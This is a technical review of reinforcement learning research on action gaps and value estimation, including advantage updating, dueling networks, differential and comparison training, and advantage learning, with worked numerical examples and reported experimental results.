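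Tallec and colleagues also analysed learning along a continuous path, where the agent can't jump to random states. The learning rates then have to shrink in proportion to δt. If they shrink faster, the weights stay at their starting values in the limit, and if they shrink more slowly, the weights can grow without bound in an arbitrarily short simulated time. Baird's constant learning rates are in this last case, so his 216 updates are not a realistic target for an agent that learns as it moves. Tallec and colleagues aim instead for similar performance after the same amount of simulated time, whatever the time step.

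Exploration also has to change when time steps are very short, because the effects of random actions chosen independently at each step average out. Deep advantage updating instead uses random disturbances that persist across steps.

Experiments on five control tasks, averaged over five runs, compared deep advantage updating with DDPG, a relative of deep Q-learning for continuous actions. Deep advantage updating was fairly insensitive to the time step on Pendulum, Bipedal Walker and Ant, but not clearly so on Half-Cheetah. With shorter steps, DDPG deteriorated on Ant and Half-Cheetah and became more erratic on Pendulum. The Cartpole results were too noisy to interpret.

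The method changes the stored functions, the learning rates and the exploration together, so these results don't show how much the advantage function contributed. Tallec and colleagues also ran DDPG with rescaled rewards and learning rates. That version performed slightly worse than the one they report, so rescaling alone doesn't seem to be enough.

Later work on continuous time starts from the advantage rate. *q-Learning in Continuous Time* (Jia and Zhou, 2022) defines a "q-function" as the instantaneous advantage of an action, which doesn't depend on the time step. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) uses the same definition.

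The dueling network of Wang and colleagues separates value and advantage without dividing by the time step. Its early layers process the image from a game and feed two streams. One outputs a single value for the state, and the other outputs a number for each action. A final layer combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + [A(s, a) − average of A over all actions].

Without subtracting the average, the network could add a constant to V and remove it from A without changing Q. Tallec and colleagues point out that the design doesn't solve the problem of short time steps, because training still fits Q in the usual way.

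The dueling network also benefits from sharing data between actions. An update for any action also updates V, whereas an ordinary network updates only the output for the action taken. Wang and colleagues tested this in a maze of three connected corridors where they could compute the exact action values. With five actions, the dueling and ordinary networks learned at about the same speed. When they added actions that did nothing, for a total of 10 or 20, the dueling network learned faster, and its lead grew with the number of actions.

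They then trained both designs, each with about the same number of parameters, on 57 Atari games. The dueling network scored higher on 43 games, including 26 of the 30 games with 18 actions. The next table gives median scores as a percentage of human performance. "Human starts" are starting positions taken from an expert's play, which make it harder for an agent to succeed by memorising moves. Prioritised replay trains more often on experiences the network predicted badly.

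| Test | Ordinary network | Dueling network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard starts | 132.6% | 151.5% |
| Human starts | 114.1% | 117.1% |
| Standard starts, prioritised replay | 123.7% | 172.1% |
| Human starts, prioritised replay | 112.9% | 115.3% |

The median improves much less with human starts. Wang and colleagues also say that the separate advantage stream makes the network robust to noise that would reorder nearly equal actions, but they didn't measure this. Their results on Seaquest, the game with the gap of 0.04, are mixed. The dueling network scored about 50,300, compared with about 16,500 for an earlier ordinary network, but with prioritised replay it scored about 930, while the ordinary network scored about 26,400.

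### Removing the offset from the discount factor

Relative Q-learning subtracts the same number from the targets in every state. This number is a positive constant κ times a weighted average of the current action values over all states and actions. Sakha, Kamalapurkar and Meyn (2026), in *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis of Relative Temporal-Difference Learning*, describe the method as a remedy for slow learning when the discount factor γ is close to 1.

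Lowering the target on every step by k lowers every action value by k + γk + γ²k + …, or k/(1 − γ). If the average action value was M before, the new average m therefore satisfies

m = M − κm/(1 − γ).

With M = 1,000, γ = 0.999 and κ = 1, the new average is about 1. Every action value has fallen by about 999, so two actions worth 1,001 and 998 are now worth about 2 and −1, still 3 apart.

The subtraction also speeds up learning. Suppose all the action values are too low by the same amount and the learning rate is 0.1. One round of ordinary updates removes a fraction 0.1 × (1 − γ) of this error, which is 0.01% when γ = 0.999. With κ = 1, a round removes about 10%.

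This error would cancel in every comparison if all the estimates rose together, but Q-learning updates one action at a time. While the estimates climb from 0 towards 1,000, an action the agent has tried more often can look better simply because its estimate has climbed further. Removing the offset makes this mistake less likely.

Sakha and colleagues report that earlier work had established the theory for values stored in a table, where relative Q-learning produces an optimal greedy policy. They extend part of it to estimates that are weighted sums of features, but only for evaluating a fixed policy. If the average weights each state and action by how often the agent visits it, learning is stable for every discount factor, and the long-run variance of the estimates stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

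They also show that the resulting estimates may be far from those of the standard algorithm. In special cases the two sets of estimates differ only by a constant, which leaves the greedy policy unchanged. In other cases, the subtraction could change the ranking of actions.

A single constant also can't remove differences in value between states. In the earlier example where state n has a value of 10n, subtracting the overall average still leaves a common term that rises by 10 from each state to the next.

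### Errors that remain

Dividing by δt scales the advantage to a convenient size, but it scales the errors by the same factor, so the chance of a wrong choice doesn't change.

Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with two actions. One leaves the state where it is, and the other moves it with an average speed of 10 plus random motion. The reward rate is the position, and the run lasts 10 units of time. If the agent moves for one time step and then stays put, it gains about 100δt on average, with a standard deviation of about 10√δt. For δt = 0.0001, this gives:

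| Difference in return divided by | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| √δt | 1 | 10 |
| δt | 100 | 1,000 |

In every row, the standard deviation is ten times the mean, so the agent needs the same number of samples to tell which action is better. Shorter time steps increase this ratio, because the mean shrinks in proportion to δt but the standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to √δt.

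Rescaling can still affect training, since a network may learn poorly from targets that are tiny or extremely variable. Wiltzer and colleagues tested this in an option-trading simulation, using ten random seeds and market models based on ten sets of stock data. A method that divided by √δt did best at all but the two lowest trading frequencies, where it came close. It beat deep advantage updating and two other methods that estimate the advantage divided by δt. Wiltzer and colleagues suggest that small averages with moderate noise were easier to learn than larger averages with very large noise. The winning method also learns the whole distribution of returns, so it differs from deep advantage updating in more than scale.

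Errors in V can also get into the advantages. Two actions lead to slightly different next states, and the error in the difference between their targets is roughly

(error in V at the first next state − error in V at the second) / δt.

If the error in V varies smoothly, it is almost the same at both next states, and the difference between the two errors shrinks with δt. But a fitted function can have errors that change sharply over short distances. With δt = 0.001, errors in V that differ by 0.01 between the two next states shift the difference between the advantages by 10. In Baird's problem, the true difference between the advantages of moving and waiting at x = 1 is 1.

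Dayan and Singh tried to avoid such errors by learning how the value changes from place to place without learning the value itself. This worked on two small, smooth problems with no randomness or discounting, where the agent already knew how the system behaved. They found that with a discount factor, the equations contain the value as well as its rate of change, so the agent has to learn the value too.

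## Why can a more accurate value function choose worse, and does training on differences help?

Methods that learn values usually aim for accurate estimates and assume that these will lead to good choices. Bertsekas (2010), in *Approximate Policy Iteration*, calls this hypothesis "reasonable but by no means self-evident" and adds that it may be false in a given problem.

### A smaller error with the wrong order

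*Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999) gives an example with two states whose true values are 10 and 5. An agent that can move to either should move to the one worth 10.

| | First state | Second state | Squared error on each | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 | 5 | | First |
| One function | 15 | 0 | 25 | First |
| Another function | 7 | 8 | 9 | Second |

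The function with the smaller error makes the wrong choice. Squared error penalises an estimate that widens the gap as much as one that narrows it, but only narrowing can reverse the order.

Training on the difference instead of the values wouldn't help here. The true difference is 5. The first function estimates it as 15, a squared error of 100, and the second estimates it as −1, a squared error of 36, so a squared-error fit would still select the second function. Training on differences helps when the two values share an error, because the shared error cancels in the subtraction.

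### How learning can abandon the best policy

Temporal-difference learning adjusts a value function after every step. The temporal difference is

reward + γ × (estimate for the next state) − (estimate for the current state).

If this difference is positive, the current estimate was too low, and the algorithm raises it. In the version called TD(λ), a number λ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly each adjustment also affects the estimates for earlier states. When λ = 1 and each estimate is a weighted sum of features, the weights converge to the least-squares fit to the true values, where each state counts in proportion to how often the agent visits it.

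Weaver and Baxter tested TD(λ) on a system with two states, A and B. One action leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2, and the other reverses these probabilities. A move from B to B gives a reward of 1, and all other moves give 0. The best policy always takes the action more likely to lead to B. With γ = 0.5, the values under this policy are 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B.

The approximator has a single weight w and estimates the value of A as 2w and the value of B as w. It ranks B above A only if w is negative. Weaver and Baxter started with w = −10, which gives the absurd values −20 and −10 but the right order. They then ran TD(λ) on data from the best policy, and w converged to 0.88. This gives estimates of 1.76 for A and 0.88 for B, so an agent that chose by them would favour A.

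The agent spends 20% of its time in A and 80% in B, so the error that TD(1) minimises is

0.2 × (2w − 0.64)² + 0.8 × (w − 1.44)².

The error is lowest at w = 0.88, where it is 0.50. It is 1.74 at w = 0 and keeps rising as w becomes more negative, so every weight that ranks the states correctly has more than three times the minimum error.

Always favouring B earns 0.64 per step on average, and always favouring A earns 0.04. However, Weaver and Baxter's agent compares only the estimated values of the next states. If it also counted the immediate reward, then even with w = 0.88 it would choose correctly in B and wrongly only in A, earning 0.4 per step.

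The failure also depends on a very restricted approximator. Both features and both true values are positive, so a least-squares fit can't produce a negative weight. With an added constant c, the estimates would be 2w + c and w + c, and w = −0.8 and c = 2.24 would fit the true values exactly. Weaver and Baxter built another system, with three states and two features, in which TD(λ) moved from an optimal policy to a worse one. The true values there are 12.16, 12.16 and 12.96, and again the approximator has no constant term for the roughly 12 common to all three states.

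### The effect in backgammon

Weaver and Baxter looked for the same loss of playing strength in backgammon, the best-known success of temporal-difference learning. Bertsekas recounts in *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* that a program by Gerald Tesauro trained against itself for several months and then nearly defeated the human world champion.

Weaver and Baxter used TD(λ) to train many small networks by self-play and measured each network's win rate over at least 2,000 games against a fixed benchmark program, PUBEVAL. In about half the runs, the win rate rose, dropped noticeably and then recovered. In the others, it generally rose throughout. Both groups finished at a similar level, about 0.8. They repeated the measurements with other opponents of similar strength and found the same dip.

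In ordinary self-play, the policy changes with every update and so do the true values, so a dip in the win rate doesn't show whether the estimates are getting better or worse. Weaver and Baxter therefore froze a network at the start of a decline, after 6,500 games of training. The frozen network played the games while a copy learned from them without playing. To estimate the true values, they collected 2,000 positions from games between the frozen network and PUBEVAL and played each position out 200 times.

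The copy's win rate fell from 0.46 to 0.30. Its estimated value error rose at first, which could explain the start of the decline. The error then fell by half while the win rate kept falling.

Chance variation in the 200 playouts adds about the same amount to every error measurement, so the true error probably fell by slightly more than half. But this was a single run, and Weaver and Baxter note that the dip is smaller with lower learning rates or larger λ. The networks in the self-play experiment also recovered. The result is good evidence that accuracy and playing strength can move in opposite directions during training, but only weak evidence that training ends with a poor policy.

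Strong game programs combine their value estimates with lookahead. Bertsekas writes in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* that the player produced by training AlphaZero, a chess program, is too inaccurate to use directly. During a game, AlphaZero looks several moves ahead and applies its estimates only to the positions it reaches. Tesauro's backgammon program also looks ahead, then plays out simulated games from the positions it reaches.

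### Learning from an expert's comparisons

Tesauro had trained an earlier backgammon network on comparisons. His *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1989) notes that training a network to score moves requires an expert to assign a number to each one, including the many bad ones, and that experts don't usually think in such numbers. Recording which move the expert chose is easier.

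The network receives two board positions that could result from the current move, and its target output is 1 if the first is better and 0 if the second is better. An unrestricted network could give contradictory answers, for example by preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. Tesauro prevented this by building the network from two identical halves. Each half reduces one position to a single number, and the output depends on the two numbers with opposite signs. Swapping the positions therefore reverses the answer, and the numbers put all the positions in one consistent order. (A reward model has the same structure, with responses in place of positions.)

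The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. He trained a separate network for each of five types of position and tested each network on 200 positions he had set aside. "Bearing off" means removing pieces from the board, and "bearing in" means bringing them home first. The table gives the share of positions in which the network chose the same move as Tesauro.

| Type of position | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
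|---|---|---|
| Bearing off | 82% | 83% |
| Bearing in | 54% | 60% |
| Opponent bearing off | 56% | 54% |
| Opponent bearing in | 60% | 66% |
| All others | 58% | 65% |

With 200 test positions in each row, differences of 6 or 7 points could partly be chance. The comparison-trained networks also did better in full games. They won 64% of 2,000 games against Gammontool, a commercial program, while the score-trained networks won 59% of 500. Against Tesauro himself, the win rate rose from about 35% to 42%. He also reports fewer and less serious blunders.

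The comparison-trained network for the last category had about 300 weights, while the score-trained one had about 8,000, so greater capacity can't explain the improvement. But the input coding also differed, and Tesauro says removing noise from the expert's scores may account for some of the reduction in blunders. He expected comparisons to make the network more sensitive to differences between close alternatives, but he didn't test close alternatives separately. Training was slower because each position needed comparisons with all the rejected moves, typically around 20, instead of scores for three or four.

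### Training on two copies of the system

Comparison training needs an expert. Bertsekas's differential training, from 1997, learns differences from rewards. It runs two copies of the system side by side under the same policy, with independent random events. If the copies are in states x and y, the algorithm estimates

G(x, y) = V(x) − V(y).

To find the equation for G, write down the usual equation for each state's value, V(x) = E[R + γV(x′)] and V(y) = E[S + γV(y′)], where R and S are the rewards in the two copies and x′ and y′ are the next states. Subtracting the second from the first gives

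G(x, y) = E[R − S + γG(x′, y′)].

This equation has the same form as an ordinary Bellman equation, which relates a state's value to the values of the next states. The pair (x, y) replaces the state and the difference in rewards replaces the reward, so ordinary temporal-difference learning can estimate G. Adding 100 points to the reward at every step has no effect because the extra points cancel in the difference, and the algorithm never has to fit the large value that the extra reward would create.

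In Weaver and Baxter's two-state system, the approximator estimates 2w for A and w for B, so its estimated difference is w. The true difference is −0.8. Differential training with λ = 1 therefore converges to w = −0.8, which puts the states in the right order and matches the true difference exactly.

Let e(x) be the error of the estimate for state x. When the estimate of G is the difference between two weighted sums of features, differential training with λ = 1 minimises the average of [e(x) − e(y)]² over pairs of states drawn independently from the same distribution. This average is twice the variance of e. Ordinary least squares with a free constant term minimises the same variance, so in this setting differential training finds the same weights as TD(1) with a constant added to the approximator. It removes an error shared by all states, but an error shared only by the options in one state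 can still take up the approximator's limited flexibility.

### Training on states that compete

Weaver and Baxter's own algorithm, STD(λ), uses a single copy of the system and trains only on states that the agent could have chosen between. It applies when each state has at most two possible next states, which they call siblings. Suppose the agent moved to x when it could have moved to the sibling x*. It then receives a reward R and moves to y, whose sibling is y*. Writing V̂ for the estimated value, the algorithm computes

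d = R + γ[V̂(y) − V̂(y*)] − [V̂(x) − V̂(x*)].

It then updates the weights w and a running record z of feature differences:

w ← w + (step size) × d × z

z ← γλz + φ(y) − φ(y*).

Here φ is the list of features of a state. With λ = 0, z is φ(x) − φ(x*), so a positive d raises the estimate of x relative to its sibling. The procedure is ordinary TD(λ) with differences between siblings' features in place of the features.

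The reward R is not a difference, because the agent never learns what the sibling would have brought. When the agent goes to x, the algorithm trains V̂(x) − V̂(x*) towards the value of x alone. When it goes to x*, the algorithm trains the opposite difference towards the value of x*. If the agent goes to x in a share p of these choices, the combined target is

V̂(x) − V̂(x*) → p × V(x) − (1 − p) × V(x*).

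A policy that chooses by coin toss has p = 0.5, so the target is half the true difference and always has the right sign. Other policies distort the difference.

In the two-state system, the target for B minus A under the best policy is 0.8 × 1.44 − 0.2 × 0.64 = 1.02, compared with a true difference of 0.8. Weaver and Baxter started STD(λ) from w = 0.88, the value TD(λ) had ended on, and w moved to about −0.98, which ranks B first. They prove that in this system STD(λ) never ends with a worse policy than the one it learns from.

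That guarantee depends on the values being positive. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every value by 2 and leaves the best policy unchanged. The values under that policy become −1.36 for A and −0.56 for B, and the target for B minus A becomes

0.8 × (−0.56) − 0.2 × (−1.36) = −0.18.

STD(1) would now rank A above B. Weaver and Baxter say that the target always has the right sign when the policy prefers the better state, but the sign can be wrong when values are negative. Because p and 1 − p are usually unequal, a value common to both siblings doesn't cancel.

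They also tried the algorithm on the acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that resembles a gymnast swinging on a high bar. The only motor is at the joint between the links, and the reward is the height of the tip above its lowest possible position. A hand-written controller chooses between two opposite torques every 0.1 seconds. With γ = 0.95, the controller's policy has a value of about 24.4, and the opposite policy, which always chooses the other torque, has a value of about 0.4.

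The approximator again had one weight, on a feature that is higher for states the controller avoids. A negative weight reproduces the controller's policy, and a positive one produces the opposite policy. Both algorithms learned from the controller with λ = 1. TD(λ) converged to a weight of 13.4, which gives the worse policy, and STD(λ) converged to −394.1, which gives the better one.

The experiment's design determined the signs of both learned weights in advance. The heights and the feature are never negative, so TD(λ) had to learn a positive weight. The controller always picks the sibling with the lower feature, so the feature differences are negative, and STD(λ) could fit the positive values only with a negative weight. If the controller had followed the opposite policy, STD(λ) would have reproduced that policy. The experiment therefore shows only that STD(λ) can preserve a good policy,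 not that it can improve a bad one.

### Which pairs to train on

Weaver and Baxter describe a trade-off between the two methods. Differential training fits the true difference in value, but many of its pairs consist of states between which the agent never has to choose. STD(λ) trains on the pairs that the agent does choose between, but it fits a weighted version of the difference. (Reward models can have a similar mismatch between the pairs they train on and the pairs they later rank.)

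The number of irrelevant pairs can be very large. In a system with 1,000 states and two possible next states for each, there are at most 1,000 pairs of siblings but 499,500 pairs of different states.

An example with three states shows how a more accurate value function can lead to worse choices. From state B, one action leads to C with probability 0.9 and to A with probability 0.1, and the other has these probabilities reversed. A and C both lead back to B, and leaving C gives a reward of 1. The only decision is at B, where aiming for C is better. The value function has a single weight w and estimates the values of A, B and C as w, 3w and 2w, so any positive w leads to the right choice.

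Differential training draws the two states of each pair independently. These are the pairs of different states it sees under the best policy, with γ = 0.9:

| Difference | Share of pairs | True difference | Weight that would fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C minus B | 83% | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| B minus A | 9% | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| C minus A | 8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent only chooses between A and C, but 92% of the pairs include B. The least-squares fit to all the pairs is w = −0.25, which ranks A above C. (Weaver and Baxter's printed formula gives −0.47, apparently because of an algebra error, but the sign is negative for every γ with either formula.) STD(1) converges to about 3.97, which has the right sign but makes the gap almost four times too large.

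The shares in the table assume that the two copies start in random states, or that they occasionally pause and fall out of step. The system returns to B on every second step, so if both copies start in B, they are always in B at the same time, and the only unequal pairs consist of A and C. Differential training would then learn the correct weight of 1. With a simulator, a developer could also start the two copies from sibling states, so that more training pairs match real choices.

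The result also depends on the policy that generates the data. If the agent usually goes to A instead, the values with γ = 0.9 are about 0.43 for A and 1.43 for C. STD(1)'s target for C minus A is then 0.1 × 1.43 − 0.9 × 0.43 = −0.24, so STD(1) keeps the poor policy. Differential training converges to a weight of about 0.02, which is small but has the right sign. Weaver and Baxter don't claim that their algorithm always does better, and in this system each method fails on data from one of the two policies.

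### Subtracting the policy's average features

Melo (2011), in *Differential Eligibility Vectors for Advantage Updating and Gradient Methods*, proposes a rule for action values that avoids the distorted target of STD(λ). After the agent takes action a in state s, the ordinary update changes the weights in proportion to the features φ(s, a). Melo replaces these with

ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) − average of φ(s, b) over the policy's actions b.

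A feature that is the same for every action drops out, so the update changes only the weights that can distinguish between actions.

His example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 5 and 1. The policy tosses a coin and γ = 0.95, so the true action values are 62 and 58. The first feature is 1 for the better action and 2 for the worse one, and the second feature is 1 for both. All weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 1. Suppose the agent first takes the better action and receives 5:

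| | Better action | Worse action |
|---|---|---|
| True action value | 62 | 58 |
| After the ordinary update | 10 | 15 |
| After Melo's update | −2.5 | −5 |

The ordinary update reduces the error but puts the actions in the wrong order, while Melo's gets the order right even though it increases the error. With a suitably decreasing learning rate, his estimates settle at −4 and −8. Both are 66 too low, so the difference between them is exactly right. The ordinary method would also reach the right order eventually, because its features can represent the true values. Melo is concerned with problems where the features can't do this.

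With two actions, ψ is the difference between their features multiplied by the probability of the action that the agent didn't take. If the agent takes one action 80% of the time, updates for that action have a factor of 0.2 and updates for the other have a factor of 0.8. A value common to both actions contributes 0.8 × 0.2 in one direction and 0.2 × 0.8 in the other, so it cancels on average. The algorithm then fits the true difference between actions that the agent can choose between. Weaver and Baxter had conjectured that an algorithm with limited memory couldn't, in general, fit the true differences between siblings, and Melo's rule comes close to doing so for action values. The rule requires a policy that sometimes takes each action, because if one action has probability 1, its ψ is zero and the algorithm learns nothing.

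Melo proves that with λ = 1 his method converges to the best least-squares fit to the advantage function that the features ψ allow. Unlike Baird's advantage updating, the method doesn't need a separate value function. His proof for smaller λ requires an additional condition on the features. He ran no experiments and says the theory still needs empirical tests.

The common value adds noise to each update because it cancels only on average. If the agent in Melo's example had taken the worse action first, the update would have put that action ahead by 0.5. Averaged over the two possible first updates, the better action is ahead by 1. Raising both rewards by 100 leaves this average at 1, but the first update then puts the better action ahead by 52.5 or behind by 50.5, depending on which action the agent takes.

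## Does enlarging the gap between actions make choices more reliable?

Training on differences is meant to estimate the true gap between actions more accurately. Another approach enlarges the gap. It sets the targets for inferior actions below their true values and leaves the best action's value unchanged, so an error has to be larger to reverse the choice.

### Lowering the values of inferior actions

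*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) explains the idea with an agent that has an endless supply of cake. It can abstain, which gives no reward and changes nothing, or eat, which gives a reward of 1 but half the time leads to a bad state it can never leave. Suppose the bad state is worth −2.2 after discounting. Abstaining is worth 0, and eating is worth 1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × (−2.2) = −0.1.

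The ordinary update assumes that the agent takes the best action from the next step on, so the −0.1 applies only if the agent eats once and then abstains. But if an estimation error makes eating look better, the agent will eat every time until it reaches the bad state.

The consistent Bellman operator is a rule that turns one set of action values into the next. When an action leads back to the same state, the rule computes the action's value as if the agent repeats it. With γ = 0.9, the value of eating then satisfies Q = −0.1 + 0.9 × ½ × Q, so Q is about −0.18.

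Advantage learning, which Baird proposed in 1999 as a separate method from advantage updating, doesn't require actions that lead back to the same state. In the version that Bellemare and colleagues use, the update is

new Q(s, a) = ordinary target − α × [V(s) − Q(s, a)].

Here V(s) is the largest current action value in the state, and α is at least 0 and less than 1. The action that currently looks best has nothing subtracted. With α = 0.9, the first update lowers the value of eating from −0.1 to −0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.19, the second lowers it to −0.271, and it eventually settles at −1. In general, the final gap G satisfies G = gap + αG, so

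G = gap / (1 − α),

which is ten times the true gap when α = 0.9.

Bellemare and colleagues prove that both operators eventually give the best action its true value and keep inferior actions below it. Early estimates may rank the wrong action highest, causing advantage learning to penalise the best one, but the proof shows that this can't go on forever. The theorem assumes that the agent can represent the values exactly. The ordinary update also finds the best action in that case, so the theorem shows only that enlarging the gap doesn't ultimately stop the agent from finding it.

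### Results on a bicycle and in Atari games

Bellemare and colleagues tested the consistent operator on a simulated bicycle that had to stay upright and reach a goal one kilometre away. They stored action values on a grid with ten points in each of six dimensions and interpolated between them. Each time step lasted a hundredth of a second and typically changed the angle to the goal by less than 1/200 of the distance between grid points, so each action made little difference.

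Policies from the consistent operator could balance and reach the goal earlier in training than policies from the ordinary update, whose early policies circled endlessly. The difference was larger on a coarser grid with eight points in each dimension.

Advantage learning and a variant that also favours repeating the same action each change one line in the update rule of DQN, a standard deep Q-learning agent. Both were compared with DQN on 60 Atari games, including five used to choose α, with 100 million frames of training and ten trials per game on the other 55. At the 99% confidence level, advantage learning scored higher than DQN on 37 games and lower on one, while the variant scored higher on 35 and lower on one.

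In a second set of runs, with 200 million frames and three trials, the median improvement over DQN was 8.4% for advantage learning and 9.1% for the variant. The averages were 27.0% and 32.5%, so a minority of games accounted for much of the gain.

In one recorded episode of Space Invaders, both methods produced much larger gaps between actions than DQN did, and lower, more realistic state values. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that larger gaps reduce the overestimation caused by taking a maximum, which is worst when actions look nearly equal. Some of the improvement in scores may therefore come from more accurate targets rather than fewer reversed choices.

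### When the errors grow with the gap

Multiplying every value and every error by ten makes the gap ten times larger but changes no ranking. A larger gap helps only if the error in the difference grows by less. (The same applies to margin terms in the training of reward models.)

Advantage learning enlarges the gap without enlarging the best action's value, so its effect depends on where the errors come from. Suppose the values of the next states are already correct. Let D be the estimate for the better action minus the estimate for the worse one. Both updates subtract the same α × V(s), which cancels, leaving

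new D = gap + (error in this update's difference) + α × (old D).

D is therefore a running sum of past estimates of the gap, with older estimates weighted less. If each update brings an independent error, the errors partly average out. With α = 0.9, the gap grows by a factor of 10, but the standard deviation of the error grows only by 1/√(1 − α²), or about 2.3 times. For a true gap of 0.5 and an error with a standard deviation of 2.83, the chance of a wrong choice falls from 43% to 22%.

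If the same error recurs in every update, for example because the agent keeps reusing a small dataset, the error also grows by a factor of 10, and the chance stays at 43%. If the data consistently overrate the worse action by 0.7, each update adds 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and D settles at −2, a large gap in favour of the worse action.

Errors from limited flexibility can behave differently. In the earlier example of a coarse approximator, action a was worth 2 more than action b, but the changing common value created an error of 10 in state 3, so b looked better by 8. Suppose advantage learning uses the same approximator with α = 0.9, and the ordinary targets stay at the true values. The fitted values in state 3 then settle at 25 for a and 15 for b, so the agent correctly chooses a.

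The true gap of 2 has grown to 20, but the error is still 10. Like a baseline, subtracting 0.9 × V(s) removes 90% of the common value's effect from each update, and the running sum then multiplies the remainder by ten. With α = 0.5, the gap would grow only to 4, and the choice would still be wrong.

The bicycle results fit this explanation, because interpolation on a coarse grid produces this kind of error. The Atari results are harder to interpret, since a deep network's errors can come from all these sources.

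### Gaps of very different sizes

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, question whether small gaps are the main problem at all. They used a chain of 50 states with an exit at each end, where going left is always best. The agent estimated action values with a table or with overlapping tiles that each covered two, three or five neighbouring states. The tiles could represent the true values exactly. A policy scored 1 if it went left in every state and 0 otherwise.

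The table worked at every discount factor. With tiles, the final score dropped sharply when the discount factor was below a certain threshold, which was higher for wider tiles.

Multiplying all the rewards by 100 made every gap between actions 100 times larger but didn't noticeably change the results. This counts against one possible explanation, that low discount factors make the gaps too small. The scaling argument predicts this result if the errors grow by the same factor.

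Another possibility was that the gaps were too small relative to the values. To test this, van Seijen and colleagues added rewards that raised every action value by 100. That made no noticeable difference either.

The second test doesn't show that a large common value is always harmless. The extra 100 was the same in every state, unlike the common value in the coarse approximator example, and each round of training updated every action, so most of the resulting error was probably shared across actions.

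van Seijen and colleagues propose that the problem is how much the gaps vary between states. A simpler version of their chain shows the effect. Suppose moves always succeed and the only reward is 1 for leaving on the left. An agent k moves from the reward gets γ^(k−1) by going left, or γ^(k+1) by going right once and then turning back. The last column below gives the gap between the natural logarithms of these values.

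| Moves from the reward | Gap, γ = 0.99 | Gap, γ = 0.5 | Gap in logarithms, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 11 | 0.018 | 0.0007 | 1.39 |
| 21 | 0.016 | 0.0000007 | 1.39 |

With the lower discount factor, the gap between actions is much larger next to the reward and tiny far from it. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that squared-error training tends to produce errors of similar size in all states, which would be too large for the tiny gaps in distant states, but they say further experiments are needed to confirm this.

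Logarithmic Q-learning trains on the logarithms of the values, with a small constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This changes which errors training penalizes most, because an error of 10% now adds about the same amount to the loss whether the value is large or tiny. Taking logarithms only after training would not change which action is chosen, since logarithms preserve the order of the values. The full method uses separate functions for positive and negative rewards and averages out some of the randomness before taking logarithms.

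On the original chain, the method solved the problem at low discount factors. But the scoring treated even tiny losses in value as complete failures. With γ = 0.5, a wrong move 21 steps from the reward loses less than a millionth in discounted value, yet it alone reduced the score from 1 to 0. This strictness makes sense if the real aim is to reach the exit and the discount factor is only a training setting.

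van Seijen and colleagues also tested a deep version, LogDQN, on 55 Atari games. In tuning on six of the games, its best discount factor was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for DQN. It performed well at 0.96, but much lower discount factors such as 0.5 didn't improve it further. They suspect that other effects also contributed to its performance.

### Widening the gap too early

Advantage learning penalises whichever action currently looks worse, even if it is the best one. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (Zhang, Gan and Tan, 2022) shows the harm this can do on a chain of 11 states. Each step gives a reward of 1 in the right half and −1 in most of the left half, but the far left end gives 3. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7. Going left is always best, but going right looks better in most states until the updates have propagated the larger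 reward back along the chain.

Zhang and colleagues used a table and a perfect model of the chain, so there was no noise for a larger gap to protect against. They set both γ and α to 0.99.

| Update rule | Updates to reach the best policy | Average final gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78 | 1.65 |
| Advantage learning | 138 | 163.33 |
| Clipped advantage learning | 113 | 15.71 |

Advantage learning made the gap about 100 times larger, as the formula predicts, but took 60 more updates to find the best policy. The delay occurs because the running sum D reduces the effect of new noise by averaging, which also preserves early errors. Suppose the first ten updates each estimate the gap as −1 and all later ones estimate it as +1. An agent using only the latest estimate corrects its choice at the eleventh update. With α = 0.99, D is about −9.6 after the first ten updates and takes ten more to become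 positive.

The clipped version subtracts the penalty only from actions whose values are close to the best action's. It measures an action's value and the best action's value from a lower bound, then compares their ratio with a threshold c. With a lower bound of 0 and c = 0.9, if the best action has a value of 10, an action with a value of 9.5 gets the penalty and one with a value of 8 doesn't. The estimated values of good actions that look much worse at first can therefore rise faster.

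In tests on six small games with five random seeds each, advantage learning scored an average of 20% higher than DQN, and the clipped version scored 46% higher. On 12 Atari games with three seeds, the clipped version scored highest on eight, although Zhang and colleagues tuned its threshold separately for each game. They measured the gaps in two of the small games, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Unclipped advantage learning had the largest gaps in both, but the clipped version had higher average scores, so making the gap as large as possible is not a good aim in itself.

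The choice can be wrong even when the gap between the estimated values is large. Kolomeytsev distinguishes this gap from the gap between the true values, and applies conditions on the true gap to the estimated one only after bounding how far the estimates can be from the true values.

### Recent work on deep networks

*Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning* (2025) adapts advantage learning, a gap-increasing method, to actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy alongside a value function. It proves that, in a limiting case, its operator keeps the best action best and doesn't shrink the gaps between action values.

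*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same problem but argues for reducing noise in the value estimates. It adds that when an agent gathers its own data, unstable choices also make that data less informative, which slows learning.

Gaps can also grow without any change to the targets. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) gives DQN a final layer that adds k times the average of the network's outputs to each output, where k is a constant. With k = 2, outputs of 3 and 1 become action values of 7 and 5. The difference is still 2, but the network can represent large values with small outputs, and each update moves the values of all the actions together.

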